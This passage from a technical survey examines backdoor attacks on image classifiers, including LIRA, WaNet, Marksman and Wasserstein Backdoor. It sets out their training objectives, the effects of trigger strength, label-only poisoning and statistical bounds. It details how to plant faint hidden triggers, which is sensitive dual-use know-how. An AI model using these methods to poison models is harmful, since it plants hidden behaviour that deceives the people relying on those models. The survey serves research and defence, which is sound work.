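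An attacker who runs the training can also give the triggered images more weight, add images that teach the network which changes to ignore, or keep adjusting the trigger while the network learns. Researchers had tried all of these before LIRA.

### Earlier uses of control over training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed the weight of the triggered images. Their attacker tampers only with the code that computes the training loss, and never sees the training data or the finished model. For each batch of images, the code makes triggered copies, labels them with the attacker's target and returns

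α₀ · (loss on the clean images) + α₁ · (loss on the triggered images)

If α₁ is too small, the network never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, clean accuracy falls. This attacker cannot try several values and compare the resulting models, so the code has to set the weights during training. It computes the gradient of each loss and chooses the positive weights that add up to 1 and minimise the length of the weighted sum of the two gradients.

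This rule is useful because a small step against the shortest sum lowers both losses, unless the sum is zero. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for the clean loss and length 3 for the triggered loss. The shortest sum weights the clean loss by 0.9 and the triggered loss by 0.1, so both losses fall at the same rate although the triggered loss is three times as steep. If the shortest sum is zero, the two aims conflict directly at that point, and the gradients give no direction that lowers both losses.

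Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to train a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier that labelled 99% of triggered images as "hen". The trigger was a single pixel, and accuracy on clean images fell from 69.1% to 68.9%. A one-pixel trigger is the smallest possible by L0, but not necessarily by L∞.

One experiment compared the automatic weights with equal fixed ones on pictures of two-digit numbers, where one trigger made the network add the digits and another made it multiply them. Clean accuracy was 96.0% with automatic weights and 94.5% with fixed ones, and both backdoors also worked slightly better with automatic weights. The paper's text reports a gain in clean accuracy of 3% or more, but the published figures differ by only 1.6 points. The automatic weights also did better than any fixed share of triggered images. The attacker in these experiments chooses the trigger in advance, so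 the improvement comes entirely from how the network trains on it.

WaNet also uses a trigger chosen in advance. The attacker randomly generates a smooth pattern of small displacements and uses it to warp every triggered image in the same way, which adds no new content to the picture. During training, some images get the attacker's warp and the target label, while others get a different warp and keep their correct labels. Including this second group trains the network to respond specifically to the attacker's warp. Nguyen and Tran found that without it, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself.

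On CIFAR-10, WaNet had a success rate of 99.6% and a clean accuracy of 94.2%, and the network correctly classified 93.6% of images with a warp other than the trigger. When Nguyen and Tran repeated the experiment with eight random warps, the success rate averaged 99.4% with a spread of 0.2 points, so the attacker does not need to search for a good warp.

The same two researchers had earlier made the trigger itself trainable. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the classifier alongside a trigger generator, a second neural network that takes an image and outputs a pattern for it. They wanted each pattern to work only on its own image. For this they added a penalty to the generator's loss:

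‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two images, and g(x) and g(x′) are their triggers. The penalty is large when two very different images receive nearly the same trigger. Without it, the generator produced one pattern for all images, which suggests that a universal trigger is easier for the two networks to learn. The classifier also trained on images that carried another image's trigger but kept their correct labels.

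On CIFAR-10, this classifier assigned 99.3% of images with their own trigger to the target class. It correctly classified 88.2% of images with another image's trigger and 94.7% of clean images, so a mismatched trigger still reduced accuracy. The method does not tightly limit the size of the patterns. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) points out that image-specific triggers can have a large L2 norm.

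The input-aware attack and an attack in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) each trained a trigger generator together with the classifier before LIRA did, although Doan and colleagues describe LIRA as, to their knowledge, the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) had optimised a trigger and a classifier together without a generator. LIRA differs from the two earlier generator attacks mainly because it sets a very tight limit on how much its generator may change an image.

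### What LIRA minimises

LIRA involves two networks. The classifier f has weights θ. The generator g takes an image and outputs the change to add to it, and no value in that change may exceed ε in either direction. Doan and colleagues look for the classifier that minimises

Σ [ α · ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + g(xᵢ)), tᵢ) ]

where g is the generator that, for this particular classifier, minimises

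Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + g(xᵢ)), tᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of image i and tᵢ is the label the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The classifier's objective has a clean part and a triggered part, with weights α and β, while the generator's objective has only the triggered part. Doan and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight. When they gave one part more weight, the classifier learned that task sooner but ended with the same performance on both.

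This is a nested problem because each candidate classifier has its own best generator. Unlike Li and colleagues' algorithm, LIRA keeps updating the generator as the classifier changes, so the trigger can exploit sensitivities the classifier has just developed.

The nesting is less important than it looks, however. The generator minimises the same triggered loss that appears in the classifier's objective, and the clean loss does not depend on the generator at all. Finding the best generator for each classifier, and then the best classifier, therefore gives the same answer as minimising

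α · (clean loss) + β · (triggered loss)

over the weights of both networks at once, within the limit ε. On paper, LIRA is a single minimisation in which the two networks cooperate.

Doan and colleagues nevertheless compare the training with that of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes artificial images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. As each network improves, the other's task gets harder. Doan and colleagues argue that in LIRA, each update to the generator gives the classifier new and more difficult triggered images. The classifier shifts the boundaries between its classes to deal with them, which can harm its performance on clean images.

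As in a GAN, each of LIRA's two networks learns while the other is changing. But a GAN's networks have opposing objectives, whereas LIRA trains both its generator and its classifier so that triggered images are classified as the target class. The conflict in LIRA is inside the classifier, which has to label a clean image correctly but assign the target class to a nearly identical triggered one.

### Why the training has two stages

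The simplest way to train the two networks is to update them in turn at every step. Doan and colleagues found that this can converge slowly or get stuck in a poor solution, especially if one network is much stronger than the other. For example, the classifier may learn the triggered task almost at once, so that the triggered loss is close to zero while the clean task is far from finished. They report that progress on clean images can then slow or stall.

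Frequent updates to the generator also keep changing the trigger while the classifier is learning to recognise it. LIRA's first remedy is to train the classifier on the output of a fixed generator while updating a copy of that generator. After a set period, the updated copy replaces the fixed generator and the process repeats.

This was enough for MNIST. On the other datasets, the classifier's clean accuracy was still lower than that of a network without a backdoor. Doan and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier learns MNIST in two or three passes through the training set but needs several hundred for the others. Changing triggers throughout such a long training would constantly disturb the classifier.

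LIRA therefore divided the training into two stages. In the first, the generator and the classifier are trained alternately. In the second, the generator stays fixed and only the classifier continues training, on clean and triggered images. With this division, LIRA took almost as long to train as WaNet.

LIRA's second stage closely resembles an ordinary backdoor attack with a trigger chosen in advance, because the triggers no longer change as the classifier trains to its final accuracy. Any benefit of training the trigger and the classifier together must therefore come from the first stage, through the triggers it finds or the starting point it gives the classifier.

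### Results against WaNet

Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with WaNet on four datasets, limiting LIRA's trigger to ε = 0.005. On a CIFAR-10 image, this keeps the trigger's L2 norm to at most 0.28. Changing a 3×3 patch from black to white gives a norm about 19 times as large. Human viewers did no better than chance at picking out LIRA's triggered images.

The experiments cover two versions of each attack. In the first, all triggered images have the same target class. In the second, the target is the class after the image's true class in the list, so the classifier should label a triggered image from class 3 as class 4. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate as fractions.

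| Dataset | Target | WaNet clean | WaNet success | LIRA clean | LIRA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One for all | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | One for all | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | One for all | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | One for all | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Next class | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Next class | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
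| GTSRB | Next class | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Next class | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

With a single target, LIRA made the trigger extremely faint without visibly lowering the success rate or clean accuracy. Its lead over WaNet is small, and rounding obscures the exact size. A reported 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to just under 0.995, and 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 upwards, so the true gap on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.5 percentage points. WaNet was already so close to the maximum that no attack could have beaten it by much.

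The success rate on Tiny ImageNet is only 0.59 because the attack also depends on the classifier recognising the image's true class. To output class 4 for a triggered image of class 3, the classifier first has to recognise that the image belongs to class 3. If it mistakes the image for class 7, an effective trigger gives class 8, which counts as a failure. With a clean accuracy of 0.58, the success rate should be about 0.58 even if the classifier detects every trigger.

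Other results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, LIRA's clean accuracy and its success rate with a separate target for each class are both 0.94. In Nguyen and Tran's own tests of WaNet on a set of celebrity faces, the corresponding figures were 78.7% and 78.6%. On MNIST, however, WaNet's success rate is about four points below its clean accuracy, so the trigger itself must sometimes have failed. Clean accuracy is also not a strict ceiling on LIRA's success rate, because the generator receives the image too and could pass on information about its class.

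*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) removes the need to recognise the true class by giving the generator a second input, the class that the attacker wants. The attacker can then choose any target for any image at test time, and the trigger encodes that choice. On Tiny ImageNet, Marksman succeeded 99.9% of the time across all 200 classes, although clean accuracy was still only about 58%. Its limit on trigger size was 0.05, ten times LIRA's. But a weak trigger is unlikely to explain LIRA's 59% success rate when the target depended on the true class, since LIRA reached 100% on this dataset with a single target.

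Marksman also adds a term to the generator's triggered loss that rewards a larger L2 norm within the L∞ limit. Doan, Lao and Li included it because the generator might otherwise produce small, sparse patterns, and they wanted the trigger to spread over the whole image. The resulting triggers are faint at every pixel but not the smallest that would work.

The baselines are three older attacks, adapted to give each target class its own trigger. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates.

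| Attack with any target class | 10% poisoning | 50% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 48.7% | 99.0% |
| Reflections | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Warps | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| Marksman | 100% | 100% |

All the older attacks worked well when half of the images carried triggers, but at that rate the patches reduced clean accuracy by 5.8 points and the reflections by 3.0. Marksman reduced it by less than one point at either rate. Unlike the learned triggers, the older ones needed many examples before the network learned them reliably.

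### How much joint training contributes

Comparing LIRA with WaNet cannot establish that LIRA's results come from training the trigger and classifier together, because the two attacks differ in several other ways. LIRA adds a separate pattern to each image, while WaNet warps every image in the same way. WaNet also trains on correctly labelled images that are warped differently from the trigger, and LIRA has no equivalent.

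LIRA's trigger and the warping trigger differ in size by LIRA's own measure. If a warp moves an edge between black and white by half a pixel, the values along that edge change by about 0.5, a hundred times LIRA's limit. The viewer may notice very little, because the edge still looks like an edge. A comparison at equal ε would need a rival trigger that doesn't warp the image.

LIRA and WaNet also differ in the share of training images that carry the trigger, and this may matter a great deal. LIRA's objective includes a triggered copy of every training image and gives the triggered and clean losses equal weight, while WaNet puts its trigger on a tenth of the images. Nguyen and Tran blamed this small share when their weakest warps failed. LIRA may therefore be able to use very faint triggers partly because it shows the classifier more triggered images.

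A clean test of joint training would compare two attacks with the same generator design, ε and share of triggered images. In one, the attacker would train the generator against an ordinary, already trained classifier, then train a new classifier on the resulting triggers. In the other, the attacker would train the generator and classifier together. LIRA's main experiments do not include this comparison.

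Pang and colleagues come closest. They modified the Trojaning attack of Liu and colleagues, which optimises a trigger and then retrains the network, to alternate between the two steps. Both versions had access to the original training data. In one GTSRB test, with a square trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, the alternating version's success rate was 39 percentage points higher than the original's. On CIFAR-10, with a square 30% as wide as the image and 20% transparent, it was 36 points higher.

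These are large gains for triggers of equal size and transparency. Pang and colleagues attribute them to the joint attack's ability to adjust the trigger as training changes the network. A trigger designed to activate certain neurons may activate different ones after retraining, and the original attack does not correct for this.

However, part of the gain may come from how the joint version optimises the trigger. It lowers the loss for the target class, whereas the original attack excites chosen inner neurons. It also starts from the original attack's finished trigger and improves it further. Pang and colleagues counted a success only when the network was at least 95% confident in the target class, so the gap might be smaller by the usual measure. Their trigger was also a partly transparent square, which is very different from a change of at most 0.005 spread over the whole picture.

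Pang and colleagues' other experiments use an L∞ measure, but with one target image at a time. The attacker could change the image, the network or both. On photographs of skin lesions, they allowed a fifth of the image change that an attack on the image alone would need, and the network's confidence in the attacker's class reached about 0.25. When they instead allowed a fifth of the harm to the classification of other images that an attack on the network alone would cause, confidence reached about 0.4. When they allowed both and optimised the image and network together, it exceeded 0.8.

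On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the full image change cut the harm to other images by nearly half. Even a slight push towards the target class means that the attacker has to move the network's class boundary less far. This supports the general idea behind LIRA, that small changes to both the image and the network can replace a large change to one of them. But the experiment compares joint attacks with attacks that change only the image or only the network, and does not include an attack that changes both but optimises them separately.

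*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) also tests joint optimisation, combining it with several other changes, such as placing the trigger on the pixels that most affect the classification. Adding only joint optimisation to a simpler attack raised both the success rate and clean accuracy on convolutional networks, the type of image classifier used in most of the experiments here. These triggers, too, occupy a chosen part of the image.

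The Marksman experiments suggest the opposite, at least for the final classifier. Doan, Lao and Li trained a generator together with one classifier, froze the generator, and used its triggered images to train a new classifier from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the success rate was between 99.1% and 100% for all four combinations of two network designs, including those where the new classifier had a different design from the original.

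The final classifier therefore does not have to be trained alongside the generator. Once a good generator exists, an attacker who can only alter the training data can use it too. Joint training may still help to find the generator, since all the generators in this test were trained alongside a classifier.

Doan, Lao and Li suspect that the triggers transfer because the generator has learned to make something close to adversarial examples, which often work on several networks. If they are right, a generator trained against an ordinary classifier that has already been trained might produce triggers that are just as easy to learn. Joint training would then be largely unnecessary, and LIRA would be more like AdvDoor and Narcissus than one would expect from its objective.

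As with those attacks, some of the successes might then occur without a backdoor. The main results for Marksman and LIRA do not include the learned triggers' success rate on a clean classifier. This rate is less likely to be high for LIRA because its limit is much lower.

The experiments give good evidence that optimising the trigger helps, and weaker evidence that training it jointly with the classifier helps. Joint training clearly helped with patches when the triggers were the same size. For faint patterns over the whole image, the published comparisons do not show whether the benefit comes from joint training, the image-specific triggers or the large number of triggered images.

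### Keeping the features close as well

Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, extended LIRA to make the trigger less conspicuous in the network's features as well as in the image. Their method, Wasserstein Backdoor, adds a penalty to the generator's objective:

(triggered loss) + (distance between the features of clean and triggered images)

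The features come from the layer just before the output, where each image is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The clean images form one cloud of points and the triggered images another. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the points of one cloud would have to move to reproduce the other. It is hard to compute in so many dimensions, so Doan, Lao and Li estimate it by comparing the clouds along a limited number of directions. The penalty is meant to defeat detectors that flag unusual features.

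It also works against the backdoor. The output layer receives only the features, so it gives images with identical features the same label. If a triggered picture of a dog had the same features as the original, the classifier would still label it a dog. The trigger therefore has to change the image's features, and the change is least conspicuous if the new features lie among those of clean images from the target class.

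With a single target class, even this cannot bring the penalty to zero. If there are ten equally common classes and every triggered image goes to the first, about a tenth of the clean cloud lies in that class's region, but the whole triggered cloud does. The two clouds can match completely only if the backdoor fails. The conflict between the penalty and the backdoor is milder when each class has its own target. The trigger then moves each class's images to the region of the next class, so the two clouds as a whole could still coincide.

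The penalty also makes the training more like a contest between the generator and the classifier. In LIRA, the generator's objective contains nothing that the classifier's lacks, so the nested problem reduces to a single minimisation. In Wasserstein Backdoor, only the generator's objective includes a term that keeps the features of triggered and clean images close. Separating triggered images from clean images of their original class lowers the classifier's loss, because it makes both sets easier to label correctly. Doan, Lao and Li describe the result as an adversarial game.

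They had the same difficulty as with LIRA. Alternating updates gave acceptable clean accuracy on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet, and they again solved the problem by freezing the generator partway through training. Here, unlike in LIRA, freezing may let the two clouds drift apart while the classifier recovers its clean accuracy, because no term in the stated objective trains the classifier to keep them together once the generator is fixed.

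Doan, Lao and Li report success rates similar to those of earlier attacks and a closer match between the features of triggered and clean images. *DEFEAT* (2022) also combines a faint, adaptive trigger with a restriction on the features during training. In both methods, the classifier has to distinguish triggered images from clean ones to label them differently, while another part of the training is designed to keep their features alike.

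## Experiments that vary the strength of the trigger

Measuring the success rate at several trigger strengths shows how much reliability an attacker loses by making the trigger fainter. Researchers have done this in two ways. Some train one backdoored classifier and weaken the trigger only in the test images, which shows how well the backdoor works when the trigger is fainter than the one it was trained on. Others train a new classifier for each strength, which shows how faint a trigger the attacker could have chosen for training. The two methods can give very different results for the same trigger.

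### Weakening the trigger after training

Most early experiments used the same trigger in training and testing. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that such attacks are vulnerable when the test trigger differs from the training trigger, and explored how a defender could use this.

In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested how weakening a trigger affects an attack. They started from the strength used in the attack's original paper, divided it by larger and larger whole numbers, and recorded clean accuracy and attack success each time until success fell below 90%. They tested WaNet's warp, a blended pattern and a sharpening filter. In all three, success declined as the trigger weakened and dropped steeply once it was very weak. They published the results only as curves, so it is hard to say how fast success fell.

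It is also unclear which of the two methods they used. They describe one classifier, trained with the full-strength trigger, but in their formula the classifier changes with the trigger, which would mean training a new one at each strength.

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied seven attacks. For each attack, they trained classifiers at a range of trigger strengths and tested every classifier at every strength. The table gives some of the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where 5% of the training images carried the trigger. "Full" is the highest strength they tried for each trigger, and "half" is half of that.

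| Trigger | Trained full, tested full | Trained full, tested half | Trained half, tested half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended cartoon picture | 99.9% | 14.4% | 96.9% |
| Blended noise | 100.0% | 15.6% | 98.8% |
| Square patch (opacity) | 100.0% | 46.5% | 99.9% |
| Sine wave | 96.5% | 19.8% | 66.3% |
| Warp | 99.8% | 65.3% | 95.5% |

These rates include test images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would still have a rate of about 10%. Halving the opacity of the cartoon picture at test time therefore removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but an attacker who had planned for the fainter picture would have lost only three percentage points.

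The linear example suggests why. Training does little to make the classifier more sensitive to a trigger once triggered images get a confident answer. A classifier trained on a strong trigger needs little sensitivity to reach that confidence, so the same trigger at half strength may not push images past the class boundary. A classifier trained on the half-strength trigger has to become about twice as sensitive, and the full-strength trigger then pushes images well past the boundary.

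The measurements fit this. With the cartoon picture at an opacity of 0.07 in training and 0.3 in testing, the success rate was 98.9%. With those opacities swapped, it was 10.1%. Training with a slightly fainter trigger than the one used in testing can also work better than using the same opacity for both. At a test opacity of 0.1, the success rate was 94.1% for the classifier trained at 0.07 and 89.9% for the one trained at 0.1. This slightly reduced clean accuracy, by under two points in all the tests.

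Strengthening the trigger does not always make it more effective. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, a classifier trained with a flower 8 pixels wide responded to that flower 99.8% of the time but to a 14-pixel flower only 31.1% of the time, close to the rate expected on that dataset if the trigger had no effect. Enlarging a patch changes the pattern as well as strengthening it, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes.

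They also mixed faint and stronger patches in the same training set. With any single training strength, the success rate was 10.6% or lower at some test strength. With mixtures, at the same overall poisoning rate, the lowest success rate across the test strengths was between 67.0% and 92.8%. The steep drop in the test-time experiments therefore comes partly from training on only one strength.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor learned from one pattern also responds to different patterns. On CIFAR-10, the original pattern succeeded 99.5% of the time. Variants chosen at random within a limited set of directions around it averaged 75.0%, and variants that a generator kept close to the original in the network's features averaged 97.1%. Variants outside that set of directions scored 10.1%, which suggests that the direction of a change at test time matters as well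 as its size.

A single figure for "trigger size" may be misleading because the training and test triggers can differ. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how conspicuous backdoors are, makes this point about Narcissus, whose test trigger is larger than its training trigger. An evaluator who measures only the poisoned training images will underestimate how visible the trigger is at test time.

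### Training a new classifier for each strength

When the classifier is retrained for each trigger strength, the success rate stays high for longer as the trigger weakens, then falls quickly. For the cartoon picture on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.9% at an opacity of 0.3, 99.4% at 0.2, 89.9% at 0.1, 78.8% at 0.07, 46.1% at 0.05 and 12.2% at 0.03. The rates at 0.3 and 0.2 differ by only 0.5 percentage points, so testing only those two opacities would have suggested that strength hardly matters.

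Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, ran a similar series of experiments with optimised triggers. Their attacker can alter images and labels in ImageNet's training set but does not control the training, and wants to make the classifier assign any image to any of the 1,000 classes. They call this a universal attack, but each class has its own fixed pattern.

One network generates all the patterns. It receives a graph in which links join classes with similar features, so that similar classes get related patterns and poisoned images for one class help the victim's network to learn the others. The generator minimises

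(1 − β) · max(0, p − PSNR) + β · ℓ(f(x + T_t), t)

where T_t is the pattern for target class t, f is an ordinary classifier that someone else has already trained, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises a pattern only if the image's PSNR falls below the threshold p. Above the threshold, making the pattern fainter brings no reward.

The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 victim network at five thresholds. The second column converts each PSNR into the root-mean-square change per colour value, in levels out of 255. The last column comes from a version without links between classes.

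| PSNR threshold | Change in levels | Linked patterns | Unlinked patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 12.8 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 dB | 10.2 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 dB | 8.1 | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 dB | 6.4 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 dB | 5.1 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

Going from 28 to 34 decibels halves the trigger's overall magnitude and lowers the attack's success rate by ten percentage points. Most of that drop occurs between 30 and 32 decibels. The smaller changes between other settings may be noise, since the paper reports success rates of 91.3%, 92.7% and 93.8% in different places for what appears to be the same setting at 30 decibels. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 69.7% throughout, the same as without a backdoor.

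The links between classes affected success far more than the threshold did. At 34 decibels, the unlinked patterns were no more visible by PSNR than the linked ones, but they almost never worked. Too many links also reduced success, to between 72.0% and 82.9%. Faintness alone therefore does not determine the success rate, even within one attack on one dataset.

The poisoning rate for this table appears to be 0.62%, or eight images per class. The caption has 0.062%, but other tables list the same results at 0.62%. In a separate test, reducing the rate to two images per class lowered success from 93.8% to 72.0%, a larger drop than from halving the trigger's strength.

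### Why LIRA's success hardly changed

Doan and colleagues state that LIRA's success rate barely changed for ε between 0.001 and 0.1, a hundredfold range, whereas a twofold reduction was enough to weaken the ImageNet attack. LIRA's limit applies while the generator trains, so they are comparing attacks trained separately for each limit. Their statement does not mean that a finished LIRA backdoor would still work with a trigger a hundred times weaker than the one it learned.

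Both results could come from curves of the same shape, flat at first and then steep, if LIRA's drop begins at a much lower strength. At LIRA's main setting of 0.005, PSNR is at least 46 decibels. For images of equal size, this trigger has at most a quarter of the overall magnitude of one at 34 decibels. The question is why LIRA works with such a weak trigger.

Control of training is the most likely reason, because it let LIRA train the classifier on so many triggered images. The effect of the poisoning rate in the ImageNet attack, which used only eight altered images per class, also supports this explanation.

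*A4O* provides a closer comparison. Vu and colleagues trained classifiers with a fixed noise pattern blended in at a ratio of 0.005. With ordinary blending, this changes no colour value by more than 0.005, the same limit as LIRA's. They used only one target class, and about a tenth of the training images carried the trigger. The success rate was 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and 10.9% on Tiny ImageNet, where LIRA reached 100%. A single target and a fairly high poisoning rate are evidently not enough to make a trigger of this size work. However, LIRA's trigger is also optimised and adapted to each image, so this comparison cannot show which of the remaining differences explains its higher success rate.

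(The failed trigger was not harmless on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 49.0%, against about 59% for the other attacks. If the network cannot see the trigger, a tenth of its training images seem to have the target label at random, and it may learn to guess that label whenever it is unsure.)

The same noise pattern succeeded 99.6% of the time on CelebA, so the smallest workable trigger depends heavily on the data. Lin, Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast with the cartoon picture. At an opacity of 0.03, it succeeded on retrained classifiers 12.2% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for CelebA. Their CelebA images have 16 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, so more small changes can add up, and the CelebA training set contained more than six times as many poisoned images.

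Adapting the trigger to each image should help too, but none of these experiments measures that benefit separately.

The number of target classes is a weaker explanation. Marksman worked for all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet when its attacker controlled the training, although learning 1,000 patterns from a few images each seems harder than learning one. The linked patterns did worse with fewer classes, succeeding 72.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 0.62% poisoning. Lin, Chen and colleagues think that ten classes are too few for the patterns to reinforce one another. But the number of classes may not be the cause, because CIFAR-10 also has smaller images and, at that rate, only about 310 poisoned images, compared with about 8,000 on ImageNet.

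The smallest change in LIRA's range, 0.001, is about a quarter of one level out of 255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. Saving the image in an ordinary eight-bit format would round it away, so a trigger that small can work only if the attacker passes unrounded numbers directly to the classifier.

### Leaving the training images untouched

Attackers can also hide an attack in ways other than making the trigger fainter, but these have their own drawbacks. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change the training labels but not the training images. The trigger must therefore be something that some training images already contain, such as an unusual colour cast. The attacker relabels the images that show the trigger most clearly, then adds it to other images at test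 time.

When the trigger is a natural image feature, some clean test images also contain it, and the backdoored classifier may assign them to the target class. Artificial triggers do not have this problem. Relabelling more images makes the attack more reliable but tends to reduce clean accuracy. FLIP, the earlier label-only attack, often reduced clean accuracy by more than eight points, averaged over six datasets, when its success rate exceeded 50%.

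To find a feature that needs few relabelled images, Xu, Yang and colleagues train three networks together. A generator G receives an image x, its label y and a random bit c, and produces a new image x̂. A recogniser Q tries to work out the bit from x̂, and a discriminator D tries to tell generated images from real ones. The objective is

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ · E[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

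where E is an average and λ sets the weight of the last term. D maximises this quantity, while G and Q minimise it. The last term makes images with c = 1 easy to distinguish from those with c = 0, and the other two keep both kinds realistic. All three networks know the label, which encourages the generator to use a variation within each class instead of turning one class into another. In most cases it chose colour, and for handwritten digits it chose the thickness of the stroke.

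After training, Q scores the real images outside the target class, and the attacker relabels those with the highest scores. On CIFAR-100, relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class, or about 250, gave a success rate of 92.1%. Relabelling 0.1% gave 45.9%. The attack was much easier on CIFAR-10, where changing about 45 labels gave a success rate of 98.5%.

Xu, Yang and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. Their tables leave some doubt about this. A clean CIFAR-10 network scores 93.9% in one table, and the backdoored network with 1% of the labels changed scores 92.6% in another, a difference of 1.3 points. The two figures may not come from matched training runs.

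In this attack, the relabelled training images show the feature only weakly, and a generator strengthens it in the test images. This is the favourable mismatch that Lin, Zhao and colleagues measured, but it means that the trigger may be visible at test time even though the training images are unaltered. The attacker must also supply the true label of each test image and have access to the training data. With access to only a tenth of that data, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

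An attack can also have a high success rate when the trigger badly damages the image. Without the label as an input, the generator still achieved a 98.9% success rate on CIFAR-10, but its outputs tended to look like a single class. Xu, Yang and colleagues trained and tested new networks on the generated images with their original labels. Accuracy was 14.3% when the generator did not receive the label and 91.2% when it did. Without the label, the generator removed most of the original content, so it is hard to call the result a successful hidden trigger.

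### One weighted loss or a set of compromises

Many of these methods optimise a weighted sum of a term for stealth and a term for attack success. *LADDER* (2024) argues that the two aims conflict and that the result is sensitive to the weights. The sum can also hide this conflict, because a faint trigger that often fails can have the same total as a stronger one that seldom does.

The success rates for the cartoon picture on CIFAR-10 show how this sensitivity can arise. Opacities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.07 gave success rates of 10.8%, 46.1% and 78.8%. Suppose the attacker scores each opacity by its success rate minus a fixed penalty for each 0.01 of opacity. An opacity of 0.05 scores higher than 0.01 only if the penalty is below 8.8 points, and higher than 0.07 only if it is above 16.4 points, so 0.05 is never the best choice. Slightly lowering the penalty from about 11.3 points moves the best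 choice from 0.01 to 0.07.

LADDER instead treats attack success, robustness, and stealth in both the picture and its frequency spectrum as separate objectives. One trigger beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The triggers that no other trigger beats form the set of best compromises, often called the Pareto front. An opacity of 0.05 belongs to such a set because it is fainter than 0.07 and more reliable than 0.01.

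LADDER searches for this set with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate triggers, varies and combines them, and retains the better ones. It doesn't need the victim network's gradients or weights. The goals still conflict, so the attacker has to choose a trigger from the set, but can first see how much each one sacrifices on one goal to do better on another.

Repeating an attack under different limits on trigger size partly shows the trade-off between fidelity and success. The five PSNR thresholds for the ImageNet attack, for example, give points along this trade-off curve. By fixing a limit, the attacker can also find points that optimising a weighted sum of the two aims would miss. This becomes laborious with more than two aims, because the attacker has to try combinations of limits.

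## Mathematical results on trigger size and on detection

The experiments described so far show that an attack worked at some trigger strength on some dataset, but not that every fainter trigger would have failed. Mathematical analysis can set lower limits on trigger strength and explain what they depend on, though only for data and classifiers simple enough to analyse. Proof is also needed to show that a backdoor would evade detectors not yet invented, since experiments can test only existing ones.

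### How far a trigger has to move the images

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies a data-only attacker with a universal trigger. There are two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker's target is class 0. The attacker picks each training image with probability ρ, adds the same pattern δ to each one picked and labels it 0, whatever it shows. The victim then trains a model to estimate the probability that an image belongs to class 1.

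The model's error is the gap between its estimated probability and the correct one, averaged over images. For a triggered image, the attacker's chosen answer counts as correct. By their definition, an attack succeeds if the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered images both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean images as the training set grows. A high attack success rate is not enough. If a backdoor worked 99% of the time however much data the victim had, its error on triggered images would stop falling while the clean model's error continued towards zero, and the attack would count as a failure.

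For the absolute gap between the two probabilities, their upper limits are

error on clean images ≤ (R + C·h) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered images ≤ (R + C·h) / ρ

R is the model's error on the poisoned data as a whole and C is a constant. The term h is the probability that a clean image lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. (Wang and colleagues take whichever class has the higher probability. If the trigger points away from the target class, it must also be at least four times as long as the distance between the class averages in its direction.)

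The poisoning rate ρ appears in both denominators. When ρ is 5%, the limit for triggered images is 19 times looser than the one for clean images, and at 0.05% it is about 2,000 times looser. Raising ρ tightens the limit for triggered images but loosens the one for clean images.

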